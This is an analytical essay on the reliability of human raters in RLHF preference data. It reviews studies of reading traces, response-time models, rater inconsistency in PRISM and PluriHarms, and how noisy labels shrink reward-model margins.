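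*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) set limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds for 60 participants and found no significant loss of quality, even at 15 seconds. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest loss. Participants found it easiest to judge short summaries with a 60-second limit, and summaries saved about as much time as the limits did. Summaries would be riskier for judging a model's answers, since they could leave out the sentence with the error.

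These results don't necessarily conflict with the puzzle experiment, because the tasks need different amounts of time. Raters can often tell from a few sentences that an article is about the wrong subject, and extra time then helps little. To find an error in an argument about a long passage, they have to locate the relevant part of the passage, which may take several minutes. Raters with less time than that have to guess or trust the argument.

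The tasks also differ in what people rely on when they run out of time. In the puzzle experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation, as raters usually do when they judge a model's answer. An irrelevant article comes with no argument that it is relevant, so a hurried judge has no particular reason to approve it.

A 30-second limit might be fine for judging whether an answer is in the requested format, but not for judging whether it gives a safe dose of a drug. For comparisons that need careful reading, a minimum time makes more sense than a maximum. A company could disable the choice buttons for the first 88 seconds of a 350-word comparison. This would prevent the fastest careless choices, but raters could still spend that time looking at something else.

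## What raters read and how long they take

Making raters wait before they choose doesn't show a company whether they read the answers. Malaviya and colleagues could estimate question writers' effort partly from their typing, but a rater comparing two answers may only click. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues tracked raters' reading by blurring all the text, so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse.

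The PreferRead dataset contains 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Together, the prompt and two answers averaged 356 words. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, paid each of them $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and instructed them to read both answers carefully and decide which was more helpful. Three people judged each pair.

The software recorded how long the mouse stayed on each word. The researchers ignored stays of under 160 milliseconds, which are too short for reading, and stays of over four seconds, when the rater had probably stopped reading. They also dropped the 1.9% of trials in which the rater read fewer than a tenth of the words. Some of those trials were probably accidental clicks, but others may have been the study's most careless judgments.

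### Going back and stopping early

In 54% of trials, raters left a section (the prompt or one of the answers) and came back to it for at least a second. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. This looks like a final check, though mouse movements can't show whether the rater was looking for mistakes or for reassurance.

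The re-reading rates don't fit well with the average of 2.47 moves between sections. Visiting all three sections once takes two moves, which leaves about 0.5 for going back, but the three re-reading rates add up to 0.9 per trial. Either many raters never opened one of the sections, or the paper counts repeated moves only once.

Raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones, even though the rejected answers were slightly shorter. Raters can often reasonably stop reading an answer that is clearly worse, but skipping the end of the chosen answer is riskier because the reward model trains on the whole text and may learn to reward an ending that the rater never read.

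Reading a passage closely doesn't guarantee that a rater will object to it. In one example, an answer to a question about what to mix into beef patties claimed that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater spent an unusually long time on that claim and then chose the answer containing it.

### Why agreement can't reveal a missed ending

Agreement in PreferRead was fairly low. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.25, which means two raters agreed roughly 62% of the time. The table compares the reading of raters who agreed with each other and raters who didn't.

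| Reading behaviour | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | more common | less common | 0.001 |
| Going back and forth between the answers | less common | more common | 0.002 |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% | 0.68 |

The first two rows may seem contradictory, since going back and forth involves re-reading. Raters probably look back once to confirm a decision, but switch repeatedly when they can't decide. How hard the pair is to judge could explain much of this. When two answers are about equally good, raters will hesitate and also disagree, so making them re-read more wouldn't necessarily make them agree more.

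The differences are also small. A difference of 23 milliseconds per word adds up to about six seconds at the average length of the two answers. The tests treat every pair of raters as independent even though each person judged ten items, so the p-values are probably too low.

De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging judgments that come from abnormally fast reading. That may be sensible for extreme cases, but their results don't support distrusting fast readers in general, because the raters who agreed read slightly faster.

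Raters who skip the same check can agree on a wrong answer, as Anthropic's crowdworkers could with dead links. The similar shares of words read therefore don't show that skimming is harmless. Suppose an answer looks better than its rival until its last sentence, which recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Raters will choose it unless they reach the end. If nobody does, they all agree on the wrong answer. If 10% reach the end, two raters will agree 82% of the time. If half do, agreement falls to 50%. More thorough reading would lower agreement until half of the raters noticed the dose.

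To measure the harm from skipping, researchers would have to plant the same error near the start of an answer for some raters and near the end for others. If raters caught the early error much more often, the difference would show how much skipping makes them miss. PreferRead contains no planted errors, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

The blurred text may have changed how people read. The times in the table correspond to about 180 to 190 words a minute, compared with a typical reading speed of 240. Raters had to move the mouse to glance at a later paragraph or check a detail in the prompt, which may have discouraged them from doing either. The blur also hid the numbers and headings that catch a skimmer's eye. But it might have made some people more careful. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because it helped them focus, and seven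 disliked it because it slowed them down.

### Reading without the blur

People also concentrate on the beginnings of answers when they can see all the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where people were looking while they compared answers from well-known language models. The final dataset contains 695 side-by-side comparisons by 59 Mechanical Turk workers, who chose their own topics and asked their own questions.

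On average, raters gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They quickly finished short answers and reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones. Some barely read the answers, even though the team had already removed workers whose gaze rarely fell on the text and whose summaries of the conversation were weak.

When two answers appeared side by side, people read the left one faster. They focused on the opening words of the right answer and on text a little further down in the left one. Companies can randomize which side each answer appears on so that neither benefits overall, but an error may still be easier to miss on one side.

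Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which answer each worker would choose. A reward model that used only the text was right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the workers' gaze and mouse movements was right 64% of the time. Removing the gaze data lowered its accuracy to 63%, and removing the mouse data instead lowered it to 61%. The mouse data helped most with long answers, where people had to scroll.

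The 64% is probably a little too high, because the team chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons it later used for testing. With all the features, the model was right 61% of the time.

The team also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score their answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. Predictions that used mouse movements but not gaze raised it by 0.35, while adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19. The gains are small, but they suggest mouse movements contain information about preferences that the text doesn't.

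People tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read further into it. This helps a model predict their choice, whether or not the choice is a good one. It doesn't show that mouse movements can identify careful raters, because a rater who likes a confident but mistaken answer may read all of it.

Some methods use gaze features without tracking raters' eyes. GazeReward, introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), adds these features to a reward model. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that another model predicts them from the text. The predicted features therefore can't show whether a particular rater skipped the end of a response.

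### How time could measure the strength of a preference

Total response time is much easier to collect than gaze, since any website can record it. Several recent methods use it to estimate how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Most rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

In this model, a person comparing answers A and B gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide:

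evidence at time t = vt + noise

The drift v is how much more the person values A than B. The noise is a random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +a and B if it reaches −a. The boundary a represents caution, so people with a higher boundary take longer and choose more consistently.

If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the averages over many choices are:

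mean choice = tanh(av)

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av)

mean choice / mean time = v/a

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with v as the difference between the scores and 2a as the reliability b. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same kind of prediction about choices as an ordinary reward model, but it also predicts how long they take.

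The table shows what happens as the preference for A gets stronger, with a set to 1.

| Drift v | Share choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.25 | 4 |

Raising v from 0.5 to 2 greatly changes both the share of raters who choose A and the average time they take. At v = 2, nearly everybody already chooses A. Doubling v again would lead only about two more raters in 100 to choose A, but it would halve the average time. Response time can therefore distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one when choices barely can.

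### Gains in simulations and with real people

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) bases its algorithm on the ratio of choice to time. The algorithm must find the option a person likes best within a fixed amount of that person's time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three datasets of real choices, then simulated further choices. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used times as well as choices. Times helped most when preferences were strong, as the table would suggest, and made little difference when preferences were weak.

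A reward model usually sees each pair of answers only once, so it has no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by estimating the expected time for each pair. They then train the reward model to minimise the average of:

(Y − (T − t)g − tr)²

Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the time the rater took, t is the estimated average time, g is a rough first guess at the difference in reward, and r is the improved estimate. The term with g corrects for errors in t. Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean time is 0.48, but t is 0.6. Dividing the mean choice by t gives 1.61. If g is 1.8, the corrected estimate is 1.96.

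Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple linear rewards, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while their method's error grows much more slowly. Their method also did better in an experiment with AI-generated images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The choices and response times in that experiment came from a simulation of the drift-diffusion model, so it is a good test of the mathematics but doesn't show whether real raters behave this way.

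Real raters also differ from each other, so a vote can mislead even when everyone is careful. Suppose 70 raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30 strongly prefer B (v = −2). A wins about 52% of the votes, but the average drift is −0.25, in favour of B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover this average even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Another theoretical paper, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), shows that a model can adapt to new kinds of raters from response times and choices together, which it can't always do from choices alone.

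Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 real choices in which 98 people picked either a small payment today or a larger one later. They compared the estimated average preference with a target calculated from each person's own choices. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences point in the same direction, was about 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them. The estimate from choices alone was already very close to the target, so response times could improve it only slightly. Choosing between two sums of money also takes much less reading than comparing two essays.

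*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the drift-diffusion formulas and assumes only that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method ranks a rater's comparisons by time and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger margins. It compares times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length, so that slow readers aren't mistaken for people with weak preferences. With simulated times, it matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data, but its test on real answer comparisons, the best such test, gave a disappointing result.

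They then tried it on MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. The table shows how well the resulting reward models did on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

| How the method ranked comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (standard method) | 52.6% |
| At random | 47.7% |
| By response time | 47.2% |
| By the rater's stated strength of preference | 53.2% |
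| By agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Ranking by time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than the standard method. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra questions in MultiPref obscured any relationship, because raters also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities of each answer. Ranking by agreement worked much better, but it requires several judgments of each pair and could give extra weight to mistakes that raters share.

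Even without extra questions, reading would take up most of the recorded time. The drift-diffusion model treats reading as a delay before the decision starts. If that delay adds 10 units to every time in the table of drifts, the ratio of mean choice to mean time rises by only 6% between v = 2 and v = 4, instead of doubling. In the 2024 study's simulations, ignoring the delay hardly mattered, but the delay is likely to be much longer and more variable when raters have hundreds of words to read. Researchers could start the clock when a rater finishes reading, but many raters decide before then.

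### When a fast choice means no reading

Careless raters are a more serious problem, because a fast choice can mean either that one answer is clearly better or that the rater didn't read either. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* acknowledges that crowdworkers' attention varies and that their response times may be unreliable.

In the model, a hasty rater has a low boundary, a. A careful rater with a = 1 and a strong preference, v = 2, has a ratio of mean choice to mean time of 2. A hasty rater with a = 0.2 and a weak preference, v = 0.5, has a ratio of 2.5, and so seems to have the stronger preference despite picking the preferred answer only 55% of the time. Many repeated choices would reveal the inconsistency, but raters seldom judge the same pair more than once.

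The damage depends on how a method uses response time. In a hypothetical example, 100 raters compare a correct answer with a longer, wrong one. Ninety read carefully and slightly prefer the correct answer (a = 1, v = 0.5). The other ten choose the longer answer almost instantly, after 0.02 units of time. The correct answer still wins by about 66 votes to 34, and dividing the mean choice by the mean time across all raters gives 0.38 in its favour.

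The method of Echenique and colleagues weights each choice separately. With a = 1, a very fast choice made in time t has a weight of about 1/t − 1. A choice that takes 0.5 units has a weight of about 1, and one that takes 0.02 units has a weight of 49. In the example, the ten careless raters would shift the average from 0.5 in favour of the correct answer to about 4.5 in favour of the wrong one.

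These large weights do no harm if everyone follows the model, because people with that boundary almost never decide so fast. The proof also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, but the ten careless raters are less cautious than the others. Estimating the boundary from the data, as the method does in practice, wouldn't fix the problem in this example. The estimate depends heavily on the fastest choices. By a rough calculation, it would be about 0.2 instead of 1, and the careful raters' slower choices would then have almost no influence.

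Kaufmann and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to extreme response times because it uses only their order. A two-second choice counts only as faster than a 40-second one from the same rater. The method compares raters only with themselves, so someone who always rushes doesn't outrank everyone else. But if a usually careful rater answers one item without reading it, the method will still treat that choice as the strongest preference in its group.

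Even a rater who reads everything can be quickly and confidently wrong. The drift measures how much better an answer seems to the rater. If an authoritative tone makes a false answer seem much better, the rater will choose it quickly, and a method that treats fast choices as strong preferences will give that answer a larger reward margin.

Reading traces could at least help with the careless choices. A company could treat a fast choice as a strong preference only if the rater had opened both answers and spent a plausible amount of time on each. For other fast choices, it could ignore the time and use only the vote. Studies of response-time methods haven't tested this combination of reading traces and response times on real answer comparisons.

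## Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Mouse movements and response times can show how much a rater read, but not whether the rater had a settled opinion. One way to test this is to have the same person judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for these repeats in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Raters in both gave single items a score out of 100, which is a different task from preference comparison.

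PRISM contains conversations between language models and people from varied backgrounds, who scored the models' replies during the conversations. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States read 150 requests to an AI assistant and score how harmful a helpful, accurate answer would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests to study disagreement.

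### What counts as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They set the cut-off for similar prompts at 0.9 for PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, which doesn't. If one rater's scores for two similar items differed by 15 points or more, they counted the pair as inconsistent.

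| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% | 16.3 points |

Raters sometimes gave very different scores to the same or similar items. One PRISM rater saw a model answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing a reactor's automatic shutdown.

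The researchers chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores, which they consider more than ordinary noise. But if the shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% would be at least that large, so the 36% in PluriHarms isn't surprising in itself. The researchers also tried a stricter and more informative rule on a wider set of pairs, counting only gaps of at least twice the rater's own standard deviation. A bell curve would put about 5% of pairs in that group, but the actual figures were 15% for PluriHarms and 21% for PRISM. Very large gaps were therefore common, though some of them may be between items that deserved different scores.

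The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. An appendix gives 43,933 similar pairs at the same cut-off, 55% of them inconsistent. The average gap of 23.7 points seems to come from this larger set. If 547 of the 683 pairs had gaps under 15 points, the other 136 would have to average nearly 60 for the overall average to reach 23.7.

### Gaps that raters were right to leave

The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but only 65 pairs also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, which a good rater should often score differently. The larger count probably includes many more pairs with different answers.

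After Ghafouri and colleagues also required the answers to come from the same model, 44 pairs remained, with an average gap of 35 points. These pairs are much better evidence of inconsistency. But the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 pairs don't show how often raters were inconsistent. Raters also scored replies within conversations, where the same words can be a better reply at one point than at another.

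The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. The researchers themselves judged that four of the seven weren't equivalent. In one, a prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Raters scored them 28 and 51 on average, which is the order the researchers expected. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the expected direction. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions would imply more large gaps than the 240 it counts.)

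The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test.

| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their score for the app question by over 30 points, but scores moved in both directions and the average hardly changed. That looks like random error. The average for the reactor request fell by 15 points when the wording changed, which looks more like systematic error. The reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, though, since only one presents the aim as maximising power output.

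### Do inconsistent raters have no opinion?

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats by the likely cause of the gap in scores. They attributed 25 to *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no opinion but have to enter something. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that some people's answers to the same political questions, months apart, were almost unrelated. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four gaps probably came from confusion or inattention, and one from a real but unsettled opinion.

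The researchers sorted the gaps partly by the subject of the conversation. They treated a gap over a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it, and they put all 18 gaps over greetings and similar small talk in that group. But a rater who had an opinion and clicked without reading could have produced the same scores.

### Lower harm scores from less consistent raters

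The researchers also asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on what is harmful. For this they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three models agreed. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same rater's scores

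A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among prompts picked at random. A lower ratio counts as more consistent, and most raters averaged below 1.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency isn't symmetric noise.

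However, the ratio counts any spread within a theme as inconsistency, even when the prompts deserve different scores. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. A careful rater might give 10 to a question about how background checks for gun buyers work and 90 to one about how to evade them, which would raise the ratio. A rater who notices only that both are about guns, and gives both 80, would look more consistent. Scoring by subject alone would also raise the scores of mild requests, so it could explain part of the 13-point difference.

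A ceiling effect could also contribute, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by the rater's own variance removes the simplest form of this problem, but not all of it, since that rater's random groups would also vary little.

Suppose one theme has five serious prompts that deserve scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and another has five mild ones that deserve 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Two raters agree perfectly on which prompts are worse, but the strict one adds 40 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100, and the lenient one subtracts 40, down to the minimum of 0.

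| Rater | Average score | Ratio, serious theme | Ratio, mild theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lenient | 21 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The strict rater gives every serious prompt 100 and so appears perfectly consistent in that theme. The lenient rater also looks consistent in the mild theme, where most scores are 0. If most of the themes in the analysis contain serious prompts, the ceiling would make strict raters look more consistent overall. The paper reports no test for this. A reanalysis could test it by recomputing the correlation without the prompts that a rater scored near either end of the scale.

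### How many harm labels changed

According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters shifts average scores by over 13 points and reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures look too large to be the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the difference in average score between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

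To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, or 7%. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, and neither filter alone changed that many verdicts.

Even 11% would matter if it held for ordinary data, but PluriHarms is full of borderline requests, whose verdicts can easily change with who votes. The paper doesn't compare these results with randomly chosen halves, which would also have changed some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. If the ratio favours strict raters, using it as a reliability weight would mostly make the reward model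 stricter.

### Which traits the researchers measured

Before scoring any prompts, the PluriHarms raters answered 60 questions about themselves. None came from the need for cognition scale, and the raters took neither a cognitive reflection test nor a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. The psychological measures were:

| Measure | Questions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey, short form | 10 | Guiding values, such as power or benevolence |
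| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 20 | Concern for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity |
| Interpersonal Reactivity Index, short form | 16 | Empathy |
| Mini-IPIP, intellect and imagination | 4 | Openness to ideas |
| AI literacy survey | 8 | Familiarity with AI |

Li and colleagues also recorded age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, the importance of religion, sexual orientation, social media use and experience of online abuse.

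The four questions on intellect and imagination come closest to measuring need for cognition, but the analysis can't isolate their effect. Li and colleagues condensed the psychological measures into three factors, one of which combined openness to ideas with empathy, AI literacy and concern for harm and fairness. Ghafouri and colleagues used the three factors, along with the demographic and behavioural variables, to predict the inconsistency ratio. The coefficient for the factor that includes openness was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.005. Neither this factor nor any other trait was significant at the 5% level. Ghafouri and colleagues report similar results for PRISM but provide a table only for PluriHarms.

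With 97 raters in the model, it is a little too strong to conclude, as the researchers do, that the absence of moderate or large effects rules out simple screening by these traits. Women's average ratio was 0.044 higher than men's. This difference was not significant, but it is about half a standard deviation of the remaining differences between raters. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to a whole standard deviation, so a moderate effect remains possible.

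Any trait also had fairly little to explain, because stable differences between raters made up about 11% of the variation that the traits left unexplained, compared with about half for differences between themes. The traits did little better at predicting the harm scores themselves, accounting for 2.3% of the variation. Need for cognition might predict just as little, but the study didn't test it.

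### Could it just be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they remain among raters who passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items. The inconsistencies were also more common with some kinds of content and wording, which the researchers wouldn't expect from carelessness alone.

The PluriHarms raters seem to have been reasonably attentive. Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining 100 gave three clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and three clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

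This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, but not occasional lapses. The median rater finished in 65 minutes, including the 60 personal questions and a break, which left less than 26 seconds per prompt. At that pace, a person can pass three checks and still skim some of the other prompts.

The link with content and wording doesn't rule out inattention either. People may pay less attention to a greeting than to a political argument, and a skimmer may react to the word "alarms" but miss a duller phrase with the same meaning. The analysis also doesn't use the time raters spent on each item. If gaps were smaller when raters took longer, inattention would be a more likely cause.

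Raters who pay attention may still lack a stable opinion. A conscientious rater can read "Hello" and a polite reply three times without knowing what score to give.

### When disagreement is a mistake

So far, the disagreement has been between scores from the same rater. When two raters disagree, one may be wrong, or they may want different things. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how to interpret the disagreement depends on the raters' role, which may be to stand in for the system's designers, provide evidence, or make decisions on behalf of the public.

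| Raters' role | Example | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' preferences | Choosing an excited or neutral tone | Noise, because the designers' preference is the standard |
| Provide evidence about facts | Checking a medication dose | Somebody is wrong |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | Judging whether song lyrics are offensive | The split is part of the answer |
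| Decide as representatives of the public | Choosing whether a model should take a political stance | People disagree, and a fair procedure has to settle it |

If 60 of 100 raters find some lyrics offensive and the question is what the community thinks, the finding is 60%, and reducing it to "offensive" would discard information. When 60 of 100 approve a dose, however, the useful question is whether the dose is safe. Coyne accepts that a majority vote can be defensible for factual questions, but it would often have made the results worse among Wen and colleagues' readers, who approved most of the wrong answers after RLHF.

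A company may need raters in several of these roles. Coyne points out that OpenAI's InstructGPT team openly aimed to match the researchers' preferences, while Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. If a company tells raters only to choose the better answer, they have to guess which standard applies, and their different guesses will look like low-quality data.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets. Raters disagreed about how long an answer should be, how it should be organised, whether a creative answer was to their taste, and whether the model should have refused. They also preferred answers suited to users with different backgrounds and goals. Even careful raters could disagree in these ways.

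But hurried raters also use length and layout as cues instead of checking the answers. One person may choose the longer answer because they want the detail, and another because it looks well researched. Their votes are identical, so researchers can't tell from the comparison alone who wanted the detail and who took a shortcut. They could put an error in the longer answer, as in the planted-error experiments, and see who still chooses it.

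Repeating items helps in a different way, by showing whether raters are consistent with themselves. A difference in values is a more plausible explanation when two raters disagree but each repeat their own judgments than when a rater contradicts their own earlier judgment, which is hard to explain that way. Consistent raters may still be interpreting the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each could be consistent, and clearer instructions might end the disagreement.

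To test raters' consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The test would miss systematic errors, however, because a rater who always trusts confident answers will approve the same confident but false answer both times. It could also overstate inconsistency if the raters give scores. Someone who scores one answer 90 and later 70, and its rival 40 both times, is inconsistent by the 15-point rule but would pick the same answer both times if asked to compare the two.

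PluriHarms provides evidence that raters differ from each other in stable ways. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average scores instead. This improvement would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise. It doesn't prove that the raters hold different values, because some may just use higher numbers.

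How researchers ask the question also matters. When Dsouza and Kovatchev's students judged the same answers singly and in pairs, only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. If settled values had caused most of the disagreement, more of the same items should have divided the students both times. But with only two students per item, some of the mismatch is probably due to chance.

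### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

Careful people can be expected to disagree about fiction. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of short stories. They were chosen from 70 applicants for their English and their experience of reviewing stories. In each pair, one story was by a model trained to reason at length and the other was by a model without that training. The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and couldn't declare a tie.

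Two students made the same overall choice only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had flipped coins. To find out where the variation came from, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + r + s

Here p is the probability that a student picks the reasoning model's story, a is the average leaning, r is the student's general leaning towards one kind of model, and s is how much better one story in the pair seems to readers in general. Six questions for each of three match-ups between models gave 18 fits. In 12 of them, r varied more between students than s varied between pairs of stories, so the reader mattered more than the stories.

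The median variance was modestly higher for students (0.38) than for pairs (0.28). If the average student is evenly split on an average pair, a student one standard deviation above average would pick the reasoning model's story about 65% of the time. For a pair one standard deviation above average, the average student would pick it about 63% of the time. These estimates are very uncertain because each fit had seven students and 20 pairs.

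The researchers argue that the disagreement reflects taste rather than carelessness. The students kept a steady pace, and all seven agreed on some pairs in which one story seemed clearly better. Six students' overall choices matched their verdicts on at least one quality fairly closely, but the quality differed from student to student. Some seemed to care most about engagement and others about emotion.

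This is plausible, but each piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At a typical reading speed, 108 seconds is enough for about 430 words, so the fastest student may not have finished both stories. The paper lists three unanimous pairs, but seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60. Someone who chose a story on a first impression could also have answered the questions about its qualities to match that choice. Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have done something similar when one obvious fault led them to mark others.

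Students' general leanings and most readers' preference for the same story together explained less than half of the variation in the students' choices. The rest may come from individual readers' taste for particular stories, or from choices that the same reader would reverse the next day. Each student judged each pair only once, so the study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

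## Swapped choices, wrong labels and the reward model trained on them

Some labels come from raters who guess or misread, or from a student who would have picked the other story a day later. A reward model trains on these labels along with all the others. The harm they do depends on how many there are, but even more on whether they are skewed in the same direction.

### When the wrong labels are random

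Suppose a share p of raters would choose the better of two answers if nobody slipped, and accidents then flip a random share e of the labels. The better answer keeps (1 − e)p of the votes and picks up e(1 − p) from people who meant to vote against it, so:

observed share = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. With b set to 1, the reward margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, slightly less than half its original value. The better answer still gets the higher reward, as it would for any e below 0.5.

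The table shows what the same 20% of flips does to other pairs.

| Raters who prefer the better answer | Observed share after flips | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Wrong labels shrink the difference in reward between two answers most when one is clearly better. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, that difference cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so a disastrous answer ends up scoring only a little lower than a fairly poor one.

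Guessing does half as much damage as flipping, because a guesser is right half the time. If 30% of raters guess, the effect is the same as flipping 15% of the labels.

An error rate of 20% is plausible. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same answer 68% of the time when they repeated a comparison. If each choice had a 20% chance of departing from a stable preference, two choices would match 68% of the time (64% with both right and 4% with both wrong). By the same reasoning, the error rate would be about 15% where participants had first rated one answer much better and 29% where they had rated it only slightly better. Some participants may simply have changed their minds, though.

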